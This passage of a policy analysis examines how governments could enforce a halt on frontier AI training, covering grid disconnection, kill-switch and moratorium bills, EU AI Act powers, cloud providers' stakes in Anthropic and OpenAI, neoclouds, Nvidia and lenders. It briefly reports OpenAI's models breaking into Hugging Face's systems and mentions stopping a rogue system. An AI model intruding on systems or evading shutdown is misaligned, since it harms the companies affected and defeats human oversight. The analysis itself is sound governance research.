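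| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses compute abroad | Backup power delays the stop; permanent generators on site may prevent it |

Data centres have batteries and generators so that they can keep working when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Even one day of backup could be too much if the goal is to stop a rogue system that does damage by the hour. It matters less for a training halt, because ordinary emergency generators run out of fuel within days unless someone delivers more. A grid disconnection could therefore still enforce a halt lasting months. On-site gas plants are a more serious obstacle than backup power.

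The legal problem is the same for both kinds of site. A utility normally has a duty to serve its customers and can disconnect them for reasons set out in law, such as unpaid bills or danger to the grid. A customer's choice of software isn't one of these reasons. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

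### Three bills and the companies they would bind

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, explains that the bill would amend the Homeland Security Act and require certain companies with frontier models to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order these companies to slow or shut down models after a catastrophic incident.

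This duty falls on developers, so it would bind Google and SpaceX, which build models, but seemingly not CoreWeave, which only rents out machines. The trigger is also a poor match for a halt, because a government that fears the next model wants to stop training before a catastrophe, when the unfinished model won't have caused any incident. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain more generally that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

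The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is closer to a halt. It would ban the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities and temporarily pause advanced AI development. A pause on development applies most naturally to developers. To make cloud companies responsible as well, a law would need to forbid them from knowingly supplying machines for a prohibited run and specify how much they must do to find out what their customers are running. Otherwise, a provider could reasonably argue that the ban applied only to its customer.

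Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would apply directly to the owners of compute. Nobody could start, continue or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws on the safety of AI products, the sharing of economic gains, and the effects of data centres on their surroundings. The bill covers sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. CoreWeave needed 1,472 watts per chip in 2024. At that rate, 20 megawatts would power about 13,600 chips, far fewer than a frontier cluster contains.

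A construction moratorium would leave existing chips running. The day after it became law, a developer could begin its largest training run yet on machines already installed. The effect would come later, as the supply of compute stopped growing; at the recent rate, it would otherwise grow nearly sevenfold in two years. The bill could also prevent companies from installing chips that had already been delivered, if courts decided that installing them in a finished building counted as construction or upgrading. The bill doesn't define either word, so it is also unclear whether a company could replace failed chips with newer ones.

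Some of the bill's less prominent provisions would be useful for a halt. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, covering its energy use and all the financial vehicles involved in its operation, and could verify them through subpoenas and inspections. These reports would provide part of a register of sites and owners, though the bill doesn't require them to identify tenants. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training, to countries without comparable laws, so that construction doesn't move abroad.

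The moratorium would require compute providers to stop building, but neither it nor the Kill Switch Act, as its sponsors have presented it, would require a cloud company to disconnect a customer's training run.

### What the European Union can order

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger written powers over models than any US law does. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and sell it under their own name. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

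The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act are mainly over products on the market. The act generally exempts research and development that takes place before a model goes on sale, so the Commission would struggle to justify an order to stop a training run, particularly one in Texas. It can bar the resulting model from sale in Europe, which might discourage a developer that needs European customers. A ban would have much less effect on a company that wanted the model for its own research, and that kind of use is one of the main reasons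 for wanting a halt. The act's chapter on general-purpose models places no duty on the cloud companies that supply the chips.

### Order the developer, the cloud or both?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, believes that the US government could already make American companies pace their development. Events in 2026 give this view considerable support. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026). The administration also has a voluntary framework for testing models before release, which it finalised in August but reportedly declined to publish. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the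 framework is voluntary only in name.

A company may comply with a demand the government has no clear right to make, because it needs official goodwill for other things. That would probably be enough for a short halt by all the big American developers, especially as several of their leaders have asked for a slower pace. It is a poor basis for a long halt, because the company with the most to lose would eventually sue. Its lawyers could point out that export controls concern the spread of models and that the release framework concerns models that already exist. If the company won even a temporary injunction, its competitors would have little reason to keep obeying.

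If no statute allows the government to stop Anthropic's training, it can't gain that power by sending the order to a cloud company such as Amazon. Going through the cloud companies has a better legal basis in two cases. The first is when the customer is foreign, because the government can use export controls and sanctions to restrict what an American supplier provides. The second is an order under the Defense Production Act, which covers services and facilities and so applies naturally to a company that rents out machines. In both cases the government would be regulating the supply of compute, and wouldn't have to prove that training a model was unlawful.

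The developer would probably also raise the First Amendment, because US courts have treated computer code as a form of speech. Whether training a model counts as speech is an open question. An order limiting the use of large computers for any purpose would be easier to defend than one forbidding a company to create a particular model, but it would stop far more than frontier training. If officials narrowed the order to frontier runs, the developer could argue that they were restricting what it may create.

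The government should still first order American developers themselves to stop, and use orders to cloud companies as a backup. Ordering the developer avoids most of the difficulty with compelled monitoring, because the government can demand records from the company that made them. The backup works only if a statute covers both developers and cloud companies.

Without such a statute, a cloud company that obeys an invalid order may breach a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, and its customer can sue unless the order comes under a law that protects the company from damages. A developer that obeys an invalid order loses time on its own project but doesn't face that risk.

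## Would the cloud companies be reliable enforcers?

A better statute would remove the legal risk from a cloud company, but the company would still have to do the work properly. Cloud companies would probably be reliable at closing a named customer's account, because officials would soon notice if it stayed open. There is much more reason to doubt their searches of their own machines for hidden training runs. Officials couldn't tell a half-hearted search from a thorough one that found nothing, and the companies own large stakes in the customers they would be checking.

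### What they have to lose

The newsletter Interconnected argued for treating clouds like banks in 2023, when the White House was considering customer checks for cloud companies. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, 36 of them with over $100 billion in assets, but only a handful of cloud companies matter for AI, so a regulator could keep permanent staff at each one. The big cloud companies also have large compliance departments, partly because their bank customers are demanding about audits. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies already have legal duties over child sexual abuse material and personal data.

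The cloud companies also can't move their main assets, which are data centers. A cryptocurrency exchange can move its legal home to a friendlier country in a few months, but Amazon can't move its campus in Indiana. The government with jurisdiction over a site can inspect it, fine its owner or, in the extreme, take over the site.

Government contracts also give officials some influence, though less than one might expect. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion over several years. By comparison, Anthropic alone has promised Amazon at least $110 billion. Export licences probably matter more, since American cloud companies need them to install advanced chips in places such as the United Arab Emirates.

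### How far clouds resemble banks

Besides checking customers and blocking payments, banks have to report suspicious activity. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The penalties for failure can be severe. BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in 2014 for handling payments for sanctioned countries, and US regulators barred it from some dollar business for a year. TD Bank paid about $3 billion in 2024 over money laundering, and regulators capped the size of its American retail business.

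Banks have been much better at cutting off named customers than at detecting hidden purposes. The payment network SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March 2022, ten days after the European Union ordered it to. Money laundering is harder to stop, because a bank has to infer from a pattern of payments what the money is for. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seize well under 1% of laundered criminal money. A cloud company looking for reinforcement learning among its customers' inference jobs would have to make a similar inference from patterns of computer use, and the banks' results after decades of practice aren't encouraging.

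The comparison with banks also makes cloud companies look more reliable than they would be. A payment usually passes through at least two banks, so one may catch what the other misses, while a training run can take place entirely on one company's machines. Federal examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks, and a bank can lose its licence, whereas cloud companies have no equivalent examiners and need no such licence. US law also generally stops a bank's parent company from owning more than 5% of the voting shares of an ordinary business, which limits its interest in any one customer's success.

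Banks also drop lawful customers to avoid risk, which is known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays told most of its money-transfer customers that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, where many families depended on it. Nobody had shown that Dahabshiil had done anything wrong, and a London court temporarily blocked the closure. Barclays' reasoning was commercial, since the fees from such a customer are small and the fine for a mistake could be enormous.

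A cloud company under threat of large fines might reason the same way about a university consortium or a foreign start-up that rents 5,000 chips. Their work would look suspicious because it is training, even though it is far from the frontier. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their rules would cover only customers whose work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. That seems right for a duty to keep records, but it is less convincing for a ban with heavy penalties, because a provider can't easily tell whether a medium-sized job is part of a larger run split between several clouds.

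OpenAI and Anthropic are too valuable for the cloud companies to drop, so enforcement could end up strict for small, lawful customers and lenient for the few that train frontier models. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting a provider from penalties if it has carried out a fixed list of checks. The list would have to be demanding, or providers would complete the paperwork without investigating further.

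### Stakes, rent and rivalry

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the offer price of $83, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also has notes that it could eventually convert into more shares, raising its stake to 23.6%. In February 2026, it also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, though later funding rounds have probably diluted that stake. Microsoft has also bought some Anthropic shares.

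The contracts are larger still. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $730.4 billion of compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has $70.9 billion. The table compares the two developers' contracts with each cloud company's backlog, meaning work that customers have signed for but not yet received. The backlog figure for Microsoft comes from its *FY27 Q1* results, and the figure for Amazon comes from Sean.

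| Cloud company | Main stakes | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Approximate share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 | $295 billion | 44% of $677 billion |
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic | $248 billion | 43% of $578 billion |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | at least $121 billion, from Anthropic alone | not calculated |
| Oracle | none known | about $300 billion, all from OpenAI | 57% of the $523 billion reported for November 2025 |

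These shares are rough because the contracts are counted at face value, some include optional amounts, and a backlog shrinks as the company delivers. But Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog at the time, so the estimate is roughly right. Google's total could more than double, because Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031.

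The cloud companies' dependence on AI developers looks less dramatic when measured by current revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Spread evenly over the contract, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google come to about $16.5 billion a year, or 4% of the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company. Microsoft and Google could survive the loss of either developer. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, would be in much more trouble.

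However, Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft these minimum payments in full if an order halted training but left the machines available for serving customers. Closing the account is riskier for the provider, because Anthropic can end each of these contracts if the provider doesn't fix a serious breach, and it could argue that a cut-off under an invalid order was such a breach. A cloud company therefore has a financial reason to prefer a selective halt, even though it would find that kind hardest to carry out.

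Owning shares in an AI company may give a cloud company a stronger conflict of interest than renting computers to it. If news of a halt cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, Amazon would lose about $32 billion on paper, equal to nearly three years of Anthropic's minimum payments. Amazon also couldn't use its stake to make Anthropic obey a halt. According to Anthropic's *S-1*, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the class of stock held mainly by its business partners normally carries no vote.

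But the cloud companies also compete with the AI developers they host. Google sells Gemini and Amazon sells its Nova models to many of the businesses that buy Claude. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud partners might put their own computing needs first, or learn things from hosting it that help them compete. So Google might be slow to report a breach by Anthropic because it owns 13.4% of the company, or quick to suspend Anthropic on weak evidence because Gemini would gain customers. Outsiders would struggle to tell which motive was behind its decision.

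Amazon's behaviour in June is the best available evidence, and it fits both readings. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the flaw in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, one day before the export controls.

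Amazon spoke up despite owning a large part of Anthropic. It may have acted out of public spirit, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's models, but Amazon was also reporting on a competitor. Either way, it passed on a warning and left the action to the government, which is easier than shutting down a customer's largest project and keeping it shut for a year.

### Who has leverage over whom?

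The cloud companies have a record of resisting rules they dislike. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips could go to most countries and restricted where American cloud companies could build data centers. An Oracle executive publicly attacked the rule before it was published, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to loosen it. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Nvidia and several foreign governments had also lobbied against it, so the reversal can't be attributed to the cloud companies alone.

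They have also fought individual orders. In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft withheld the emails for more than four years and took the case as far as the Supreme Court, which dropped it in 2018 after Congress changed the law. In March 2026 Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, although the Pentagon is one of its customers.

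Size also protects a company from the harshest penalties. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, told the Senate in 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were hard to prosecute, because a criminal charge might damage the economy. Hospitals, airlines and government departments run on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, so a threat to close either company would not be believable. Officials would need narrower threats, such as fines, a ban on installing new AI chips, or prosecution of executives who ignored an order to halt training.

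Governments probably have more leverage than the cloud companies in the first days of an emergency, when a refusal would be public and executives would have to defend it personally. Over the following months the companies would gain leverage, because they could sue, lobby for exemptions and help write the permanent rules.

That last activity risks regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Interconnected supports customer checks for the cloud, but calls Microsoft and OpenAI's promotion of them a classic example of such capture, because big companies can bear the cost more easily than new ones. If a compliance programme cost $50 million a year, it would take about 1% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, but a quarter of the revenue of a provider that earns $200 million. A high size threshold would spare most small providers, as Heim and colleagues intend.

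For a halt, the more worrying kind of regulatory capture is companies influencing the definition of a frontier training run. Officials will need technical advice on that definition, and most of the people qualified to give it work for companies that do the training. Google, for example, would have an interest in a definition that excluded the next Gemini.

### The conflict with competition policy

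Competition authorities want customers to be able to leave a cloud company easily, but officials enforcing a halt would want to make leaving hard for the few customers they are trying to stop.

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained large stakes in the developers and rights to share their revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The deals also required the developers to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. The staff worried that developers would find it harder to switch clouds, and that the cloud companies would see the developers' sensitive technical and business information. The staff accused nobody of breaking the law, and the report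 imposed no remedies. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as FTC chair, said in November 2026 that the Anthropic stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had feared, according to Lichtenberg.

The same facts would also help an enforcer. A provider that knows a developer's technology well can recognise a prohibited training run, and a developer that can't easily switch providers will have trouble evading the ban.

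Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a study of the cloud market on 31 July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on rented computing infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It blamed technical differences between clouds and the fees for moving data out, and it criticised Microsoft's software licensing. The inquiry group imposed no remedies but recommended that the CMA investigate, early in 2026, whether to give both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for their conduct.

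The European Commission opened three investigations on 18 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant technology platforms. Two are about whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers", with special duties towards customers and competitors, even though they don't meet the law's usual size tests. The Commission aimed to finish those within about a year. The third is about whether the law suits cloud computing, with a report due after about 18 months.

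Another EU law, the Data Act, already gives cloud customers the right to leave on no more than two months' notice, and from 12 January 2027 it bans switching charges.

The conflict over fees is minor. The hypothetical 32-terabyte checkpoint described earlier would cost less than $3,000 to move at Amazon's usual list price of about 9 cents a gigabyte, and no frontier developer would abandon a training run to avoid that fee. Even 10 petabytes of training data would cost less than a million dollars to move. Abolishing the fees would therefore make almost no difference to a halt, though it would help ordinary businesses a good deal.

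Technical compatibility matters more. If regulators made it easy to move a training run from Google's TPUs to Nvidia chips in another cloud, a developer that lost one supplier could resume with the next within days, instead of the weeks it might need now. A ban on exclusive contracts would have a similar effect, because developers would spread their work over more suppliers and lose less if one cut them off. Governments could limit the damage by writing an exception into the switching rules, so that no provider has to help move a run while a halt applies to it, but the run would still be technically easy to move.

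If a regulator made Amazon and Google sell their shares in Anthropic, the sale would serve both competition policy and a halt. The two companies would become more trustworthy enforcers and would keep their data centres and technical knowledge. Google would still compete with Anthropic, however.

Competition law could also block a voluntary halt organised by the cloud companies. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed among themselves to refuse compute to a developer, the developer could call it an illegal boycott by its competitors. The Defense Production Act partly addresses this by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a government-approved agreement, but a compulsory order would be simpler.

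### Penalties, audits and simultaneous orders

Suppose a company gains *G* by ignoring a violation, and the government has a probability *p* of finding out and imposing a fine, *F*. In purely financial terms, the fine deters the company only if *F* is greater than *G*/*p*. If Amazon could avoid the $32 billion loss on its Anthropic shares by ignoring a violation, and officials had an even chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $64 billion. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual revenue, which for Amazon would be about $72 billion on its 2025 figures. A fine of 3%, the main ceiling for model developers in the EU's AI Act, would be about $22 billion.

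If the chance of discovery were one in four, even the 10% fine would fall well short of the $129 billion needed. Better auditing is therefore as important as bigger fines, and courts may find it easier to accept. Auditors could read the power meters themselves and question engineers without managers present. They could also rent a cluster under another name, run disguised training on it and see whether the provider notices, which they couldn't learn from paperwork. Rewards for employees who report violations could also help. The US already offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in large money-laundering cases. Many engineers would have to stay silent to hide a frontier run, and any of them could become rich by reporting it.

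Fines and audits don't address a cloud company's fear of losing business to a competitor. Ordering every supplier to stop at the same time would remove that fear, because none could gain by delaying. A halt needs simultaneous orders anyway, to stop a developer that uses several clouds. Easier switching between clouds would also matter much less, since no other supplier could accept the training run.

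Developers seem to think about slowing down in much the same way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow its frontier work only if the whole industry does.

Simultaneous orders work only if they also cover the providers' own models. Google would have little reason to be lenient with Anthropic if DeepMind had to stop training too, and Anthropic would have less reason to suspect Google of using the order against it.

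## Are neoclouds weakening the leverage?

Simultaneous orders become harder to arrange as the number of suppliers grows, and neoclouds account for much of that growth. An order to the five hyperscalers alone would miss the clusters that OpenAI and Meta rent from CoreWeave and the sites that Nscale and Lambda are preparing for Anthropic. But neoclouds are getting a smaller share of new compute than Nvidia's sales figures suggest, and the biggest of them depend on companies that a government can reach. Neoclouds are a serious problem for an order addressed only to hyperscalers, but naming them in the order would reduce that problem.

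### How a neocloud pays for its chips

A neocloud usually starts by signing a multi-year contract with a company that needs a lot of chips, then uses that contract to borrow the money to buy them. It often leases the building from a data-centre developer. The customer's payments repay the loan, ideally before the chips become too old to rent at a good price.

Talks between Nscale, a London company, and Anthropic give an idea of the sums. Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026) describes a proposed $45 billion contract for a 460-megawatt facility with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. In its August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said one gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment could bring it $40 billion in revenue. At that rate, Nscale would owe Nvidia about $18 billion before it collected any rent. If the contract ran for six years, like Nscale's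 first one with Anthropic, the rent would be $7.5 billion a year. Nscale would need almost two and a half years of rent to cover the Nvidia equipment alone, and it would also have to pay for interest, power and the building.

Few young companies have $18 billion, so they rely on outside funding. Sirois (2026), in *CoreWeave Has the Backlog Lead, Nebius Has the Leverage Edge*, explains that CoreWeave uses "delayed draw" loans, which are paid out in stages and backed by its customers' contracts. Nebius, a Dutch company, gets more of its money from customers. Its chief executive said that advance payments on the agreements it signed in the third quarter of 2026 more than covered the investment those agreements required.

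Lenders typically want one reliable customer to commit to a whole site for years. As an alternative, Nvidia has started offering neoclouds a "take-or-pay" commitment on part of a site. It will pay for that capacity whether or not anyone uses it, and in return it receives a share of the rent above that minimum. Nvidia had already made a similar promise to CoreWeave in 2025, agreeing to buy capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion.

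### What Nvidia's sales show

Since the spring of 2026, Nvidia has divided its data-centre customers into two groups. It defines "Hyperscale" as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. Everyone else belongs to "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise".

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of that, and other customers bought the remaining $47.5 billion (44%), according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of the company's filing. The rows for earlier quarters in the table below use the figures Nvidia revised in August.

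| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Other customers | Other customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 52% |
| January 2025 | $19.9 billion | $15.6 billion | 44% |
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 41% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 31% |
| January 2026 | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 32% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
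| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

Customers other than the hyperscalers buy the same share of Nvidia's data-centre products today as in January 2025, and that share slipped slightly in the latest quarter. In early 2024 they bought more than half. Their purchases nearly tripled in a year, while hyperscalers' purchases grew by 71%, but this comparison exaggerates the erosion of leverage because it starts from an unusually low point in October 2025.

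In May 2026 Nvidia reported an almost even split for the April quarter, $37.9 billion to $37.4 billion. In August it moved one company into the hyperscale group because that company had changed its business model, which lowered the other customers' share for the same quarter from 50% to 43%. Nvidia didn't name the company. SpaceX is a good guess, because it began renting out its clusters in those months and the reclassified company's purchases were very uneven, ranging from $0.3 billion to $8.4 billion a quarter in the year to January 2026.

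The company is probably not one of the five hyperscalers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia attributed slightly over half of its sales in the January 2026 quarter to its top five cloud and internet customers. That is consistent with the original split for that quarter, which gives hyperscalers 54%, but not with the revised split, which gives them 68%. If the company spent about $5 billion in the October quarter, as it did in the April quarter, then customers outside the five bought roughly 49% of Nvidia's data-centre products, not 44%.

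### Why these figures overstate the shift

Besides neoclouds, the "other" group includes state-backed projects and businesses that run AI chips on their own premises. On the August call, Nvidia said that over the previous 12 months it had earned $8 billion from carmakers' own sites and $7 billion from those of banks, manufacturers and health-care companies. Together, that is about a seventh of what the group spent. Trading firms such as Jane Street are also customers. None of these businesses rents out clusters to frontier developers as a business, but their chips are still outside the large clouds.

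Neoclouds seem to be driving the group's growth. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* reports that AI clouds' purchases more than tripled in the year to April 2026. The whole group's purchases rose only 74%, by Nvidia's figures at the time.

A bigger reason for caution is that Nvidia's sales don't include chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it also supplied two-thirds of the compute added in the October quarter, and hyperscalers got all the rest, customers outside the five would have received two-thirds of 44% to 49%, or about 29% to 33% of new compute. They already owned 29% of the total at the end of 2025, so the hyperscalers' share would be falling slowly, if at all.

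This estimate is rough because it excludes Huawei's chips, all of which go to Chinese customers, and the TPUs that investors are buying to lease to Anthropic. Including either would raise the share outside the hyperscalers. But Broadcom shipped so many TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 that Nvidia's share of new compute may have fallen, which would lower the share outside the hyperscalers. A large shift away from the hyperscalers still looks unlikely on these numbers.

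Neoclouds are gaining a larger part of the outside share. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts installed at the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. Their electrical capacity would grow by a factor of 2.7, and their compute by more, since newer chips do more work per watt. World compute grew by a factor of 2.6 over a similar period. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, the 3 gigawatts would have been about 2.7 million H100e, or 13% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

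Nvidia has an interest in stressing this growth. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, presented the spread of customers beyond the hyperscalers as an answer to fears of an AI bubble. The 8-gigawatt figure was also a forecast, and construction delays are common.

### Who rents from neoclouds

Most of the money in the largest published contracts comes from frontier developers and hyperscalers. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN themselves announced the 2025 contracts in the table. The Nscale figures come from *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Reports* (Kobie, 2026). The Lambda figure comes from the research firm GlobalData, quoted in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026).

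| Neocloud | Customer | Value | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | Anthropic | about $45 billion | six years, 460 megawatts in West Virginia, agreed August 2026 |
| Lambda | Anthropic | about $35 billion | agreed in 2026 |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | $22.4 billion | three contracts signed in 2025 |
| Nebius | Microsoft | at least $17.4 billion | agreed in 2025, running to 2031 |
| CoreWeave | Meta | up to $14.2 billion | agreed in 2025, running to 2031 |
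| IREN | Microsoft | $9.7 billion | agreed in 2025 |

The table leaves out a lot. Sirois puts CoreWeave's backlog at about $132.5 billion, more than three times the value of its two contracts above. Holloway (2026) also points out in *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal* that the second Nscale deal would add to the first rather than replace it.

Neoclouds are still a minor source of compute for Anthropic. The $80 billion it has agreed to pay Nscale and Lambda is less than a tenth of the $895 billion in commitments it reported. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are more than three times that $80 billion, and it could pay SpaceX $120 billion. If a government stopped those four companies from supplying Anthropic, but not the two neoclouds, Anthropic would keep a modest share of its planned compute. That might still be enough for a smaller training run,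 and the share will grow if the second Nscale deal goes ahead.

Microsoft, by contrast, rents from neoclouds because it has more demand than its own data centres can serve. Nvidia lists hyperscalers' need for extra capacity among the causes of the neoclouds' growth, and CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus reported that Microsoft provided 62% of the company's 2024 revenue. In June 2025 Reuters reported that CoreWeave would also supply computing capacity to Google, which would rent it on to OpenAI.

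In such cases the hyperscaler usually manages the customer's account, even though it doesn't own the chips. An order to Microsoft could therefore stop a training run on Nebius's machines if the order covered every chip Microsoft controls. An order that covered only the chips Microsoft owns would miss those machines, but one added sentence could fix that. The hyperscalers can also switch off more than the 71% of the world's AI compute that they own, though nobody has published how much they rent from neoclouds.

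When OpenAI or Anthropic rents directly from a neocloud, no hyperscaler is involved, so the neocloud has to act alone, often at a site it built for that one customer.

### Pressure through Nvidia

Neoclouds depend on Nvidia much more than hyperscalers do. Google can fill a data centre with its own TPUs, while CoreWeave and Nscale have built their businesses on Nvidia's products. Nvidia expects demand to exceed supply at least until January 2028, so a neocloud that lost its Nvidia allocation would struggle to find enough chips elsewhere. Governments could request, or require by law, supply contracts under which Nvidia stops deliveries to any provider that breaks a halt.

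Pressure through the chip supply takes months to work. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so it can't stop machines that are already running. Withholding spare parts and technical support would slow a large cluster gradually as chips failed, which wouldn't help enforce a two-week halt. But a provider that received no new chips for a year would fall far behind, because the sector is more than doubling its capacity annually.

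Nvidia also has financial ties to many sites. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that Nvidia has committed $102 billion to leasing cloud capacity and data centres, $32 billion of it directly with neoclouds. At SoftBank Energy's Portsmouth campus, Nvidia has secured the land, power and building for 4.25 gigawatts of equipment that OpenAI will use. Depending on the contract, a company that holds the lease on a site may have the right to enter it or to refuse its use for something illegal.

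Like Amazon and Google, Nvidia would have a conflict of interest as an enforcer. It has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs, and under its new financing scheme it earns more when neoclouds collect more rent. It also sells to almost every developer, so it would lose revenue from a long halt whichever company broke the rules.

### Pressure through lenders

A neocloud with large debts has to keep its lenders satisfied. Loan agreements commonly require the borrower to obey the law, and a breach can let the lender demand early repayment. If the loan is paid out in stages, the lender can also withhold the next installment, which would leave a half-finished cluster without chips. CoreWeave had $66.2 billion of debt and only $4.0 billion of equity in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sirois, so it could not survive long without its lenders' support.

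A relatively small group of firms arranges much of this money. Nvidia has partnered with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for frontier labs' data centres. Financial regulators already know these firms well and could warn them that lending to a site that breaks a halt would expose them to penalties.

However, lenders want the rent to continue. They have little reason to object to a halt that only forbids training if the customer keeps paying. But if an order closes the customer's account and the payments stop, the lenders lose money too, and they would probably join the neocloud in opposing it.

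CoreWeave could hardly absorb such a loss. In the third quarter, it had operating income of $207 million on revenue of $3.66 billion, which did not cover its net interest expense of $846 million. If its costs stayed the same, losing a customer worth 6% of revenue would have wiped out the operating income. Unlike Microsoft, CoreWeave might go bankrupt if it closed OpenAI's account. A government that wanted it to comply promptly would therefore need to protect it from that loss, for instance by requiring OpenAI to keep paying during the halt.

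### More providers in more countries

The argument so far favours the enforcer, but it applies best to the few neoclouds with large American sites. Nscale is British and Nebius is Dutch, but the US government can enforce an order at the West Virginia campus just as it could at one Amazon owns. It would find it harder to enforce an order at a site in another country.

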